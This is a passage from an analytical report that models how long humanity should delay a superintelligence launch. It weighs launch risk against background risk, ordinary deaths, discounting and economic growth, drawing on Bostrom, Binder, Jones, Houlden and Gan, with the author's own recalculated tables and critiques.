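Including background risk greatly shortens the delay that a one-percentage-point cut in launch risk can justify. If a pause lowered the launch risk from 20 to 19 percent and natural causes were the only other danger, the reduction would justify a delay of about 12,000 years. At the superforecasters' lowest rate, it would justify about 1,100 years, and at a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, about 12 years (own calculations).

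Bostrom's principle still holds after this correction. Under it, utilitarians should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles the stars, which is essentially what Binder's model does, and a catastrophe during the pause reduces that chance just as one at launch does. McAleese similarly concludes from Ord's estimates that existing dangers alone would permit a delay of a thousand years, but that dangers from future technologies make it unwise to wait for hundreds.

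There is also less to gain from extending a pause the longer it lasts. With a launch risk of 20 percent, safety work can add at most 20 percentage points to the chance of success, while the probability of a background catastrophe keeps rising towards 100 percent. If b is 0.1 percent, the best time to launch is after about 29 years, when the chance of success has risen from 80 to 96 percent. After about 223 years, that chance is back to 80 percent, and any longer wait is worse than launching at once. If b is 1 percent, the best wait is about eight years, and waiting longer than about twenty is worse than launching at once (own calculations).

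If background risk never falls below some fixed level, a permanent ban on superintelligence eventually ends in catastrophe. On Binder's assumptions, even a very dangerous launch is therefore better than none. The conclusion would change if humanity could bring background risk close to zero by other means, such as arms control and better defences against disease, and could flourish without superintelligence.

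An overly cautious pause does much less harm if it eventually ends. Suppose a treaty forbids launch until the risk has fallen from 20 percent to 0.1 percent, far below the break-even risk of 0.94 percent. With b at 0.1 percent, the wait would be about 50 years and the chance of success would be 95 percent. Launching at the break-even risk would mean waiting about 29 years for a 96 percent chance of success, while launching immediately would give an 80 percent chance (own calculations).

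## Counting the people who die while waiting

Binder's model leaves out ordinary deaths during the wait, which are the main harm of a pause on the person-affecting view. These deaths are far more common than deaths from existential catastrophe would be at a background risk of 0.1 percent a year. Bostrom includes them in his 2026 paper and finds a break-even risk of about 19 percent, compared with about 1 percent using Binder's figures. Much of the gap comes from the change in ethical view, but a large part comes from a simplification that overstates how many people will die in the next few years.

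### The basic model

The aim in Bostrom's model is to maximise the number of years that people alive today can expect to live. Before launch, everyone has the same yearly death rate, m0 = 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and so lives another 40 years on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. After a successful launch, rejuvenation treatments hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, m1 = 1/1,400 or about 0.07 percent, so people live another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone at once.

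If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected remaining years of life are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1

The first term is the time lived before launch. The second is the chance of surviving until launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years (1/m1) that follow. The derivative again shows whether a little more waiting helps. With p for the launch risk at time t, it is:

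dE/dt = (e^(−m0·t) / m1) × [r·p + m1 − m0·(1 − p)]

Each term in the square brackets is a share of a 1,400-year life. A year of safety work adds r·p to the chance of having such a life. The year of waiting is itself worth m1, because people live through it. On the other side, a person has a chance m0 of dying during the year, which forfeits the long life only if the launch would have gone well. Setting the bracket to zero gives the break-even risk:

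p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

This is almost Binder's formula with ordinary mortality in place of background risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the launch risk each year (r = 0.105), p* is 18.6 percent. The best delay is again the time that safety work takes to bring the risk down to p*:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0·(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

For a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait is 9.4 years. On the model's assumptions, about 21 percent of the people now alive would die during that time. Life expectancy would still rise from 700 to about 910 years, because waiting greatly reduces the risk of dying in the launch (own calculations).

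The table gives results for other rates of safety progress, recalculated from the two formulas.

| Launch risk removed per year | Break-even risk, p* | Best delay if p0 = 20 percent | Best delay if p0 = 50 percent | Best delay if p0 = 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69.3 percent | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5 percent | 31.8 percent | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10 percent | 18.6 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
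| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom's published table matches these figures wherever the two overlap. One of his other entries looks like a slip. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, he gives a delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

Delays are longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because fast work is soon finished and very slow work isn't worth waiting for unless the risk is extreme.

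The length of life after launch affects p* less than one might expect. If success made people immortal, p* would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, because someone who dies in a failed launch loses the same extra years of life as someone who dies waiting for a safer one. If a launch added just 20 years to the average life, p* would be 6.4 percent (own calculations). Bostrom also finds that launching immediately gives people longer expected lives than never launching if the risk is below 97 percent, but this comparison leaves out the option of launching a few years later at a lower risk.

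### Discounting, a better life and risk aversion

Many people value a benefit less the further away it is. With a discount rate of ρ a year, the break-even risk p* becomes (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + r). At 3 percent, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, p* falls from 18.6 to 15.1 percent, and the best delay for a 50 percent risk grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Discounting favors a longer delay because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life, most of which lie in the distant future, while dying soon remains nearly as bad as before.

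Superintelligence might also make life better as well as longer. If a year after launch is worth q times as much as a year now:

p* = [m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/q] / (m0 + ρ + r)

With the 3 percent discount rate, p* rises to 24.7 percent if life becomes twice as good and to 32.4 percent if it becomes ten times as good. However good life becomes, p* cannot exceed (m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r), which is 34.3 percent here. If the launch fails, people lose that better life too, so those who expect to gain a lot also have a strong reason to make the launch safe.

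If life after launch is good enough, a higher discount rate raises p* instead of lowering it, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life. At r = 0.105, this happens when life after launch is more than about 1.23 times as good as life now (own calculation).

Bostrom models risk aversion by assuming that each extra year is worth less to someone who already expects a long life. In his central setting, which is taken from research in health economics, a doubled lifespan is about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would risk their remaining life for a chance of doubling it only if that chance were above 60 percent (own calculations). With the 3 percent discount rate and a doubled quality of life, adding risk aversion lengthens the best delay for an initial risk of 50 percent from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from 24.7 to 20.6 percent.

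The effect is modest, but Bostrom assumes only modest risk aversion. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Many would surely also refuse if the chance of doubling were 60 percent, and for them p* would be lower than his figures.

### The death rate is too high for a short pause

At the 2.5 percent annual death rate in Bostrom's model, about 200 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die in the next year, or roughly 550,000 a day. Bostrom himself puts the actual number at about 170,000 a day. That is 0.76 percent of the population a year, less than a third of the model's rate (own calculations).

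The mismatch arises because the model uses the same death rate at every age. Real death rates are low for much of life and then climb steeply. Both patterns can give people an average of 40 more years of life, but the constant rate makes many of the deaths happen earlier. For a pause of many decades, the error eventually reverses, because real death rates concentrate more of the deaths in those later years.

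For a short pause, today's death rate is the relevant one. Using 0.76 percent instead of 2.5 percent lowers p* at r = 0.105 from 18.6 to 6.1 percent. The formula also works for longer pauses if m0 is the death rate that people now alive will have reached by the time of launch. If that rate had risen to 1 percent, p* would be 8 percent, and launch risk would take about 17 years to fall from 50 percent to that level, compared with 9.4 years in the original model (own calculations).

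In the earlier example, a one-year pause cuts the launch risk from 20 percent to 18. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that avoids 164 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die during the year, but the earlier launch would have saved at most 50 million of them because it had only an 80 percent chance of going well, so the pause is clearly worthwhile. With the death rate in Bostrom's model, the loss would be about 160 million lives and the pause would barely break even (own calculations).

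The next table shows the other versions of the model with the same correction and without risk aversion. All figures are this report's calculations for a short pause with r = 0.105.

| Version of the model | p* at a death rate of 2.5 percent | p* at a death rate of 0.76 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18.6 percent | 6.1 percent |
| 3 percent discount rate | 15.1 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Same, with life after launch twice as good | 24.7 percent | 15.6 percent |
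| Same, with life after launch ten times as good | 32.4 percent | 24.2 percent |
| Same, with no limit on how good life becomes | 34.3 percent | 26.3 percent |

The lower rows change less because impatience now matters more than mortality. With a 3 percent discount rate, postponing a far better life by a year does about four times as much harm as the deaths. Without discounting, even a life twice as good gives a p* of only 6.4 percent. Someone who accepts a launch risk of 15 or 25 percent after this correction is therefore relying mainly on a dislike of waiting, which is a much weaker reason to gamble with everyone's life than the 170,000 deaths a day.

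### How soon a launch would save lives

The model also has death rates fall on the day of the launch. Yet Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Superintelligence could speed up much of this, but doctors would still need time to see how patients respond. Rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for lung scarring, is an example of the current pace. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (September 2026), announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* that a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval, had begun. According to the announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

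A lag of this kind has little effect on how many people die because of a pause, though it changes which people die. Suppose the treatments arrive ten years after launch. Most of the people who die during a one-year pause would then have died even without it. But the pause also delays the treatments by a year, so a similar number of other people die waiting for them a decade later. In Bostrom's basic model, a ten-year lag lowers p* only from 18.6 to 18.5 percent (own calculation).

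Medical progress that doesn't depend on the launch makes more difference. During a pause in frontier development, scientists could still use existing models to search for drugs, and trials could continue. If this work cut the current death rate by a fifth, p* in the basic model would fall from 6.1 to 4.8 percent (own calculation).

Bostrom considers a far larger improvement, in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting ten years does now, so a very long delay could make sense. If medicine alone reduced mortality to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best choice under the basic model would be to wait until the launch risk had practically vanished. Someone with a 3 percent discount rate who expected life to become twice as good would still launch at a risk of about 11 percent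 (own calculation).

DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper never estimates how likely life extension is without superintelligence. Bostrom models safety progress in several phases and eight scenarios, but treats such life extension only as a variation on the main results. He replied to the objection but gave no forecast. The objection is a good one because any realistic chance of such progress lowers p*, and that chance is implicitly zero in the main tables.

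Death rates could also rise. Bostrom thinks that if they change dramatically around the time superintelligence becomes possible, they will more likely rise than fall, since nearly superintelligent systems could spread biological weapons, power swarms of drones or help start a major war. A doubling of today's death rate would raise p* from 6.1 to about 12 percent (own calculation). But some of these dangers would come from systems that an early pause would prevent, and those dangers should not count against that pause.

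Early medical successes might also make a pause harder to sustain. A LessWrong commentary, *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, predicts a period when results from AI look extremely promising and the public begins to debate rushing ahead for the sake of health. If those results came from existing models, waiting would do less harm, but the results could easily make people less willing to wait.

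### Old and young

An average death rate hides a conflict of interest between people at high and low risk of dying soon. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that everyone has after launch in the model. Their p* is therefore zero in the basic model, and any safety progress is worth a short wait. For someone with a 10 percent chance of dying within the year, p* is about 50 percent (own calculations). If the launch risk is 20 percent, the 20-year-old should want a pause and the other person should want to launch immediately, even if they agree about every fact.

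Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not be able to wait for better odds. Grandparents may accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents. Bostrom guesses that these two effects roughly cancel out. The commentary on LessWrong adds that older people hold much of the power in Western politics, so the people in charge may have a personal interest in an earlier launch.

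Many ethicists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this priority view favours an earlier launch than a neutral count of life-years does, because the badly off gain most from speed. Poor countries have younger populations, but the age difference is too small to make up for their shorter life expectancy.

The argument depends on who counts as badly off. If it is people with the fewest years left to live, the old are worst off and the case for speed grows stronger. Counting years already lived would make the young worst off instead, but Bostrom rejects this measure. He imagines two people aged 10 and 20 who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment, when there is only one dose. He argues that the younger has no stronger claim, since both face lives of the same length. He prefers to compare total lifespans. In rich countries these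 are probably shortest for people now around 80, who have missed the medical progress that children can expect, so this measure also favours speed. The result is less clear in poor countries, where more children die young.

On another view, a life is more or less complete at about 70, and further years add little. This would justify significantly longer delays, because a launch would offer old people little and could cost young people the rest of a normal lifespan. Bostrom replies that years after 70 seem less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but much weaker evidence that years lived after age 800 would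 be worth as much as years in one's twenties.

The priority argument is also incomplete, because Bostrom identifies the worst off by how people would fare without superintelligence. In a failed launch, the worst off would be small children, who would have lived only a few years. A view that gives special weight to the shortest lives should weigh that outcome heavily, so it might well favour more caution.

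### The dispute over the paper

The harshest criticism is of the paper's restriction to existing people, which the mathematician Häggström calls a "deniability clause" in *Full speed ahead!*. He says it lets Bostrom publish calculations that favour haste and then disown them as only one perspective, while postponing the analysis that counts future generations. Häggström considers this irresponsible when superintelligence may arrive before that analysis does. He is also alarmed that launching immediately is sometimes the best option in the model even at a risk of 95 percent, in cases where waiting would bring little or no safety progress.

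Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000, let alone 20 or 95 percent. He would therefore require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent.

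Jan Kulveit raises a related objection on LessWrong, that the analysis treats the heart patient's own wishes as irrelevant and lets a planner decide when to operate. People want their children to have happy lives, they want the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answers that the patient would still make the final decision and that an analysis can inform it. But the comparison with surgery fails here, because a launch is a single operation on eight billion patients, including all those who would refuse. This failure is serious because the interests of old and young conflict. Consent is also a problem for a pause, since the people who die during it may not have agreed to wait. Still, people can end a pause if enough of them come to oppose it, but they can't undo a failed launch.

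Another critic on LessWrong imagines earlier generations reasoning the same way and risking humanity's survival for tiny chances of immortality. As stated, the objection misrepresents the model, under which a launch that will almost certainly fail isn't worthwhile if safety work can improve the odds. The objection is more troubling with less extreme odds. If ten generations in a row had each accepted an 18.6 percent risk of extinction for their own benefit, humanity would have had about a 13 percent chance of surviving (own calculation).

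Bostrom describes the person-affecting view as part of a "moral parliament", a way of making decisions under moral uncertainty that gives some weight to each of several ethical theories. He does not claim that the view is correct, but thinks it useful to work out what each theory would recommend. The critic points out that governments care about future people, since they plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead. Bostrom answers that governments still come closer to serving their existing citizens than to serving all possible future people, and spend far more on present comforts than on managing nuclear waste or preventing climate change. The critic replies that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

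A defender of the paper points out that falling birth rates and the way people handle their money suggest little concern for the distant future. The defender also cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked a simple, unqualified question. This evidence counts against the idea that most people put future generations first. But the model assumes that people give future generations no weight, which the evidence doesn't show.

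Under that assumption, as Bostrom notes, p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. A 20 percent chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain death of 20 percent of people, even though humanity continues in the second case. Anyone who thinks the first is worse cares about something that the model leaves out.

Even a little concern for humanity's survival lowers the break-even risk considerably. The figures below come from adding a separate value for survival to the basic model, using the actual death rate, r = 0.105 and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year (own calculations).

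| Value of humanity's survival, compared with long lives for everyone now alive | Break-even risk, p* |
|---|---|
| None (person-affecting view) | 6.1 percent |
| Equal | 3.6 percent |
| Ten times as great | 1.4 percent |
| Nothing else counts (impersonal view) | 0.9 percent |

Outcomes worse than death would also lower p*. The commentary on LessWrong criticises Bostrom for leaving them out and gives the example of permanent rule by one's political enemies. If a failed launch were as bad as a long, healthy life is good, p* in the basic model would halve, to about 3 percent with the actual death rate (own calculation). However, Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. His thresholds apply to the risk of death, so the tolerable risk of losing control could be higher, provided the survivors' lives were worth living.

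## Weighing faster economic growth against a yearly risk

Bostrom's model leaves open how much better life would be after a successful launch. Economists' estimates of how people trade income against the risk of death can partly fill this gap. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses such estimates to study how long society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone in any given year.

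### When to switch AI off

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g while it runs, and carries a constant hazard of extinction, d. Society runs it for T years, then switches it off for good and keeps the living standard it has reached. To keep the algebra short, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If today's consumption is 1, expected welfare is proportional to:

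W(T) = e^(−dT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

Here u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c, and being dead has a utility of zero. The derivative shows what a little more running time does:

dW/dT = e^(−dT) × [g·c·u′(c) − d·u(c)]

The first term in the brackets is the gain from growth and the second is the expected loss of life. They are equal when:

u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/d

The left side is v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. If g is 10 percent and d is 1 percent, society should run AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

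In the United States, v is about 6 today. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, which comes to $250,000 for each of the 40 years a middle-aged person has left, and average consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, because they have less use for extra consumption and more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on a coefficient, γ, which measures how quickly the returns to consumption diminish:

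- γ = 1 (logarithmic utility): u = 6 + ln c, and v = 6 + ln c. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility.
- γ = 2: u = 7 − 1/c, and v = 7c − 1. Utility never exceeds 7, however rich people become.
- γ = 3: u = 6.5 − 1/(2c²), and v = 6.5c² − 0.5. The ceiling is 6.5.

With logarithmic utility, v reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which means consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the total risk over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With γ = 2, consumption has to rise by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and brings a total risk of 4.4 percent. These results match Jones's published figures. The table shows results for other levels of yearly risk (own calculations).

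| Yearly hazard, d | γ = 1: running time and total risk | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 940 years, 61 percent | 27 years, 2.6 percent | 14 years, 1.4 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 140 years, 50 percent | 11 years, 5.3 percent | 5.7 years, 2.8 percent |
| 1 percent | 40 years, 33 percent | 4.5 years, 4.4 percent | 2.4 years, 2.4 percent |
| 1.5 percent | 6.7 years, 9.5 percent | 11 months, 1.4 percent | 6 months, 0.7 percent |
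| 2 percent | Never | Never | Never |

Under Jones's rule, society should not switch AI on at all if v already exceeds g/d. With v at 6, this happens when the hazard is above g/6, or 1.67 percent a year for 10 percent growth. The threshold is the same for every γ, because γ only affects how v changes later. The AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 1 percent a month is about seven times the 1.67 percent threshold. A hazard at that level would be worthwhile only if AI brought growth of more than 72 percent a year (own calculations).

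The column for logarithmic utility is hard to take seriously as advice. In it, the total risk society accepts rises as the yearly risk falls, up to a limit of 63 percent (own calculation). Jones prefers a γ above 1, because with logarithmic utility any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in exchange for infinite wealth. Some people's preferences may still be closer to that column than others', and in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

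He also expects poorer people to accept more risk, since extra income matters more to them. That is plausible, but the model is a poor guide to how much more risk they would accept. With γ = 2, utility falls below zero when consumption is less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year (own calculation). The formula therefore implies that well over a billion people would be better off dead, but they evidently don't believe this. A US value of life is not enough to determine how much risk the whole world should take.

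### Why longer lives count for more than greater wealth

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk at launch and lets AI reduce mortality. AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and either leaves the yearly death rate at 1 percent or halves it. The model also discounts future welfare by 1 percent a year, in addition to accounting for mortality.

The discount and death rates add up to 2 percent a year, which makes the whole future worth as much as 1/0.02 = 50 undiscounted years. With γ = 2, utility has a ceiling of 7, so the future can be worth at most 350. It is already worth 325 without AI, so even infinite wealth would add less than 8 percent. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate to 1.5 percent and raises the 50 years to about 67, which adds a third to the value of the future at any given utility ceiling.

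As a result, the highest acceptable risk is only 4.9 percent if AI brings 10 percent growth without lowering mortality, and 7.1 percent if it brings infinite wealth. If AI brings 10 percent growth and also halves mortality, the limit rises to 29 percent. If it halves mortality without extra growth, the limit is about 26 percent (own calculation). Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. To an individual, a chance of dying is equally bad whether it comes from cancer or from AI, and protection from death doesn't lose its value as people get richer.

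In this model, caring more about the future can make people accept more risk. When Jones cuts the discount rate so far that the future with AI becomes almost infinitely valuable, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent for an AI that brings infinite wealth and halves mortality. It rises partly because longer lives mean a larger population, and Jones's planner adds up everyone's welfare. But the planner must either launch now or never launch, and never launching leaves people dying at today's rate forever.

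### Adding the option to wait

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk, and his second model can include this option. Suppose society keeps growing at 2 percent a year while it waits, and safety work removes a tenth of the launch risk each year. The table compares Jones's risk limits for launching AI rather than never launching it with the break-even risk, p* (own calculations).

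| Benefit of AI | γ | Launching beats never launching below | Waiting beats launching now above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 1.01 | 35 percent | 5.7 percent |
| 10 percent growth | 2 | 4.9 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 10 percent growth | 3 | 1.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 10 percent growth and half the mortality | 1.01 | 57 percent | 9.0 percent |
| 10 percent growth and half the mortality | 2 | 29 percent | 5.2 percent |
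| 10 percent growth and half the mortality | 3 | 26.5 percent | 4.7 percent |

As with the heart patient, the highest acceptable risk for launching now is far lower than the highest acceptable risk for ever launching. Even in the case where Jones finds a 91 percent risk acceptable, waiting is better if the launch risk is above about 4.6 percent (own calculation).

At a launch risk of 20 percent, growth alone would justify launching on these assumptions only if γ is close to 1. If AI also halves mortality and γ is 2, a year's delay loses about 0.3 percent of the value of a successful future, while the safety work gains about 2.1 percent (own calculations). The loss of economic growth from a pause is therefore real but small at the launch risks people usually fear.

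*An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden 2024) adds ordinary growth and a pause to Jones's first model. Jones assumes that the economy stops growing when AI is switched off. If it instead grows at 2 percent, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 to 15 years in the nearly logarithmic case, because AI then adds only 8 percentage points to growth, and this extra growth is worth less to people who will get richer anyway. With a 4 percent discount rate, the yearly risk above which AI should stay off falls from 1.67 percent to 1.2 percent with logarithmic utility and 0.8 percent with γ = 2 (own calculations).

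The results for a pause are less favourable. Houlden considers an AI with 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly hazard, which a six-month pause reduces to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare only if the returns to consumption diminish slowly and either the hazard falls to 0.9 percent or the discount rate is low. The largest gain is 3.27 percent of the value of the future, while some losses are around 0.4 percent.

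These losses are weak evidence against pausing. With γ = 2, a 4 percent discount rate and the smaller safety gain, the pause produces a gain of 0.05 percent (own calculation). The effect is tiny either way, because society would run such an AI for only three or four years and face a total risk of about 3 percent.

Houlden also calculates the best length for a pause if the hazard falls by 10 or 20 percent a year. In one case the best pause lasts five years and cuts the yearly hazard to 0.6 percent, and in another it lasts thirteen years and cuts the hazard to 0.27 percent. In the original table, no pause appeared worthwhile in many other cases, but in August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had found local rather than global optima, and that a corrected version finds worthwhile pauses in more cases.

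Houlden reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection to the utility ceiling. New medicines and other inventions may let people live better than any amount of money could have a thousand years ago. If AI raised the ceiling, growth would be worth more, and a pause would sacrifice more, than in the rows for γ = 2 and 3.

### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Spending on safety might reduce the risk without a delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safe. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

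In Jones's baseline, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time puts the best level of spending between 5.9 and 29.5 percent of GDP. Across 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best level averages 8.1 percent. Spending at least 1 percent is best in 65 percent of the simulations, and spending nothing is best in 33 percent, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Of all these figures, only the 29.5 percent takes future generations into account.

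The baseline figure of 15.8 percent of GDP looks too high by the paper's own valuation of life. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's income, while the reduction in risk, a third of a percentage point, is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula appears to include the cost of only one of the ten years. With all ten included, the best amount to spend on a 1 percent risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile above a risk of about 2.4 percent, and 15.8 percent of GDP is the right amount for a risk of 10 percent (own calculations).

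Jones's practical conclusion could still hold after this correction. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. DT Next puts actual spending at 0.03 percent of what Jones said could be justified. The first few billion dollars probably achieve more per dollar than the model assumes, since they can pay for the most promising research. But the results depend heavily on how effective the spending is, and Jones's figures for that are assumptions.

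The same assumptions allow a rough comparison between safety spending and a pause. In the second model with γ = 2, delaying a nearly safe launch by a year is as bad as losing about two-thirds of a year's consumption, or three years' consumption if AI would halve mortality. The delay removes a tenth of the launch risk. Spending two-thirds of a year's GDP on safety would remove about 18 percent of it, and spending three years' GDP would remove about 44 percent, so in both cases spending removes more risk for the same loss. Delay becomes the better option if spending a full year's GDP would remove less than about 28 percent of the removable risk, or less than about 7 percent if AI would halve mortality (own calculations).

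A pause and extra funding will often work best together. Extra money can hire researchers and buy computing power, but it can't always speed up experiments that have to follow one another, and some research may need time more than funding.

### Uncertain growth and competing developers

These results depend on how much AI would raise growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews models whose predictions range from explosive growth to growth limited by bottlenecks. If AI raised growth to only 4 percent a year, the hazard above which it should stay off would fall from 1.67 percent to 0.67 percent (own calculation). The paper also cites scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse. If wages collapsed, most people would gain much less than the growth rate suggests, unless governments redistributed the income.

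Jones also treats the level of risk as known. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, instead study a regulator who learns about a technology both by using it and by waiting. They show how to add safety work to their model, assuming that harms are at least as hard to prevent at larger scale. If that is true of AI, a slowdown before companies expand its use could achieve more than the same slowdown afterwards.

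Developers may not follow a rule that is best for society. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces Jones's single planner with competing firms. Once the market is larger than a critical size, the firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. Jones described the same problem to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company expects the others to continue even if it stops, and thinks it may be safer than they are. A hazard well above 1.67 percent a year could therefore make a pause worthwhile for everyone without giving any company a reason to stop on its own.

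## Estimating how fast safety work lowers the risk

The rate of safety progress, r, matters as much as the launch risk, because the gain from waiting a year is roughly the product of the two. For example, cutting a 10 percent risk by a fifth lowers it by 2 percentage points, as does cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth.

In Bostrom's basic model, moderate rates of safety progress justify the longest delays. At a launch risk of 80 percent, the best wait is longest, about 20 years, if safety work removes 2.5 percent of the risk a year. If it removes 90 percent a year, the best wait is a little under two years. If it removes only half a percent a year, it is best to launch at once, because people die faster than their odds of surviving the launch improve (own calculations).

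How fast safety work must lower the risk to justify a pause depends on how much is lost by waiting. With today's actual death rate, launching immediately at an 80 percent risk makes sense only if safety work removes less than about 0.1 percent of the risk a year. On the impersonal view, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the threshold is about 0.025 percent (own calculations). Anyone who opposes a pause at such a high launch risk because it would achieve too little must therefore think safety research is nearly useless. At a launch risk of a few percent, someone who holds the person-affecting view can oppose a pause if they think safety research is fairly slow.

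### Inferring a rate from two risk estimates

A forecaster who estimates the risk both with and without a delay implicitly chooses a value for r. The AI Futures Project's worked example comes close to giving both estimates. In the example, eighteen months of full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of losing control. If the government capped the risk each company could take, that chance would fall to around 40 percent, and the United States would still stay ahead of China. The eighteen months run from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

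Gan turns these two numbers into a rate by treating the risk cap as a 12-month pause at the start of the eighteen months. Safety research carries on during the pause with its usual share of computing power. Development then follows its original path, a year late. If σ is the monthly rate at which research lowers all later hazard, the fit is:

0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ)) / σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

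The number on the right is the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 40 percent risk. On the left, 1.386 is the cumulative hazard for a 75 percent risk, which a year of research multiplies by e^(−12σ). The rest of the left side is the hazard from existing models during the pause, which starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as research proceeds.

The solution is σ = 0.0861, so a month of research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard and a year removes about 64 percent. At that rate the hazard halves every eight months (own calculation). The pause adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the models at the start of the period are still fairly safe in this scenario.

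Because the starting risk is so high, removing 64 percent of the hazard lowers the risk by only 47 percent. The table applies Gan's fit to other starting risks and compares the results with the 10 percent a year that Binder assumed (own calculations). Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers.

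| Risk without a pause | Risk after a one-year pause, Gan's rate | Risk after a one-year pause, Binder's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 40 percent | 67.5 percent |
| 25 percent | 10.1 percent | 22.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.8 percent | 9.0 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.9 percent | 4.5 percent |

Replacing Binder's rate with Gan's also lowers the break-even risk, from about 6 percent to 0.7 percent on the person-affecting view with actual death rates, and from just under 1 percent to 0.1 percent on the impersonal view (own calculations).

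None of the inputs to Gan's fit were measured. The AI Futures Project offers its numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) will be. Gan also acknowledges that equating the risk cap with a 12-month pause is a modelling assumption.

The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. A risk cap would delay development, but it would also encourage companies to choose safer but more expensive designs, spend more on monitoring, and withdraw a model that they caught misbehaving. If these precautions and the extra research contributed equally to the improvement, each cutting the hazard by the same proportion, a year of research would remove about 40 percent of later hazard instead of 64 percent (own calculation).

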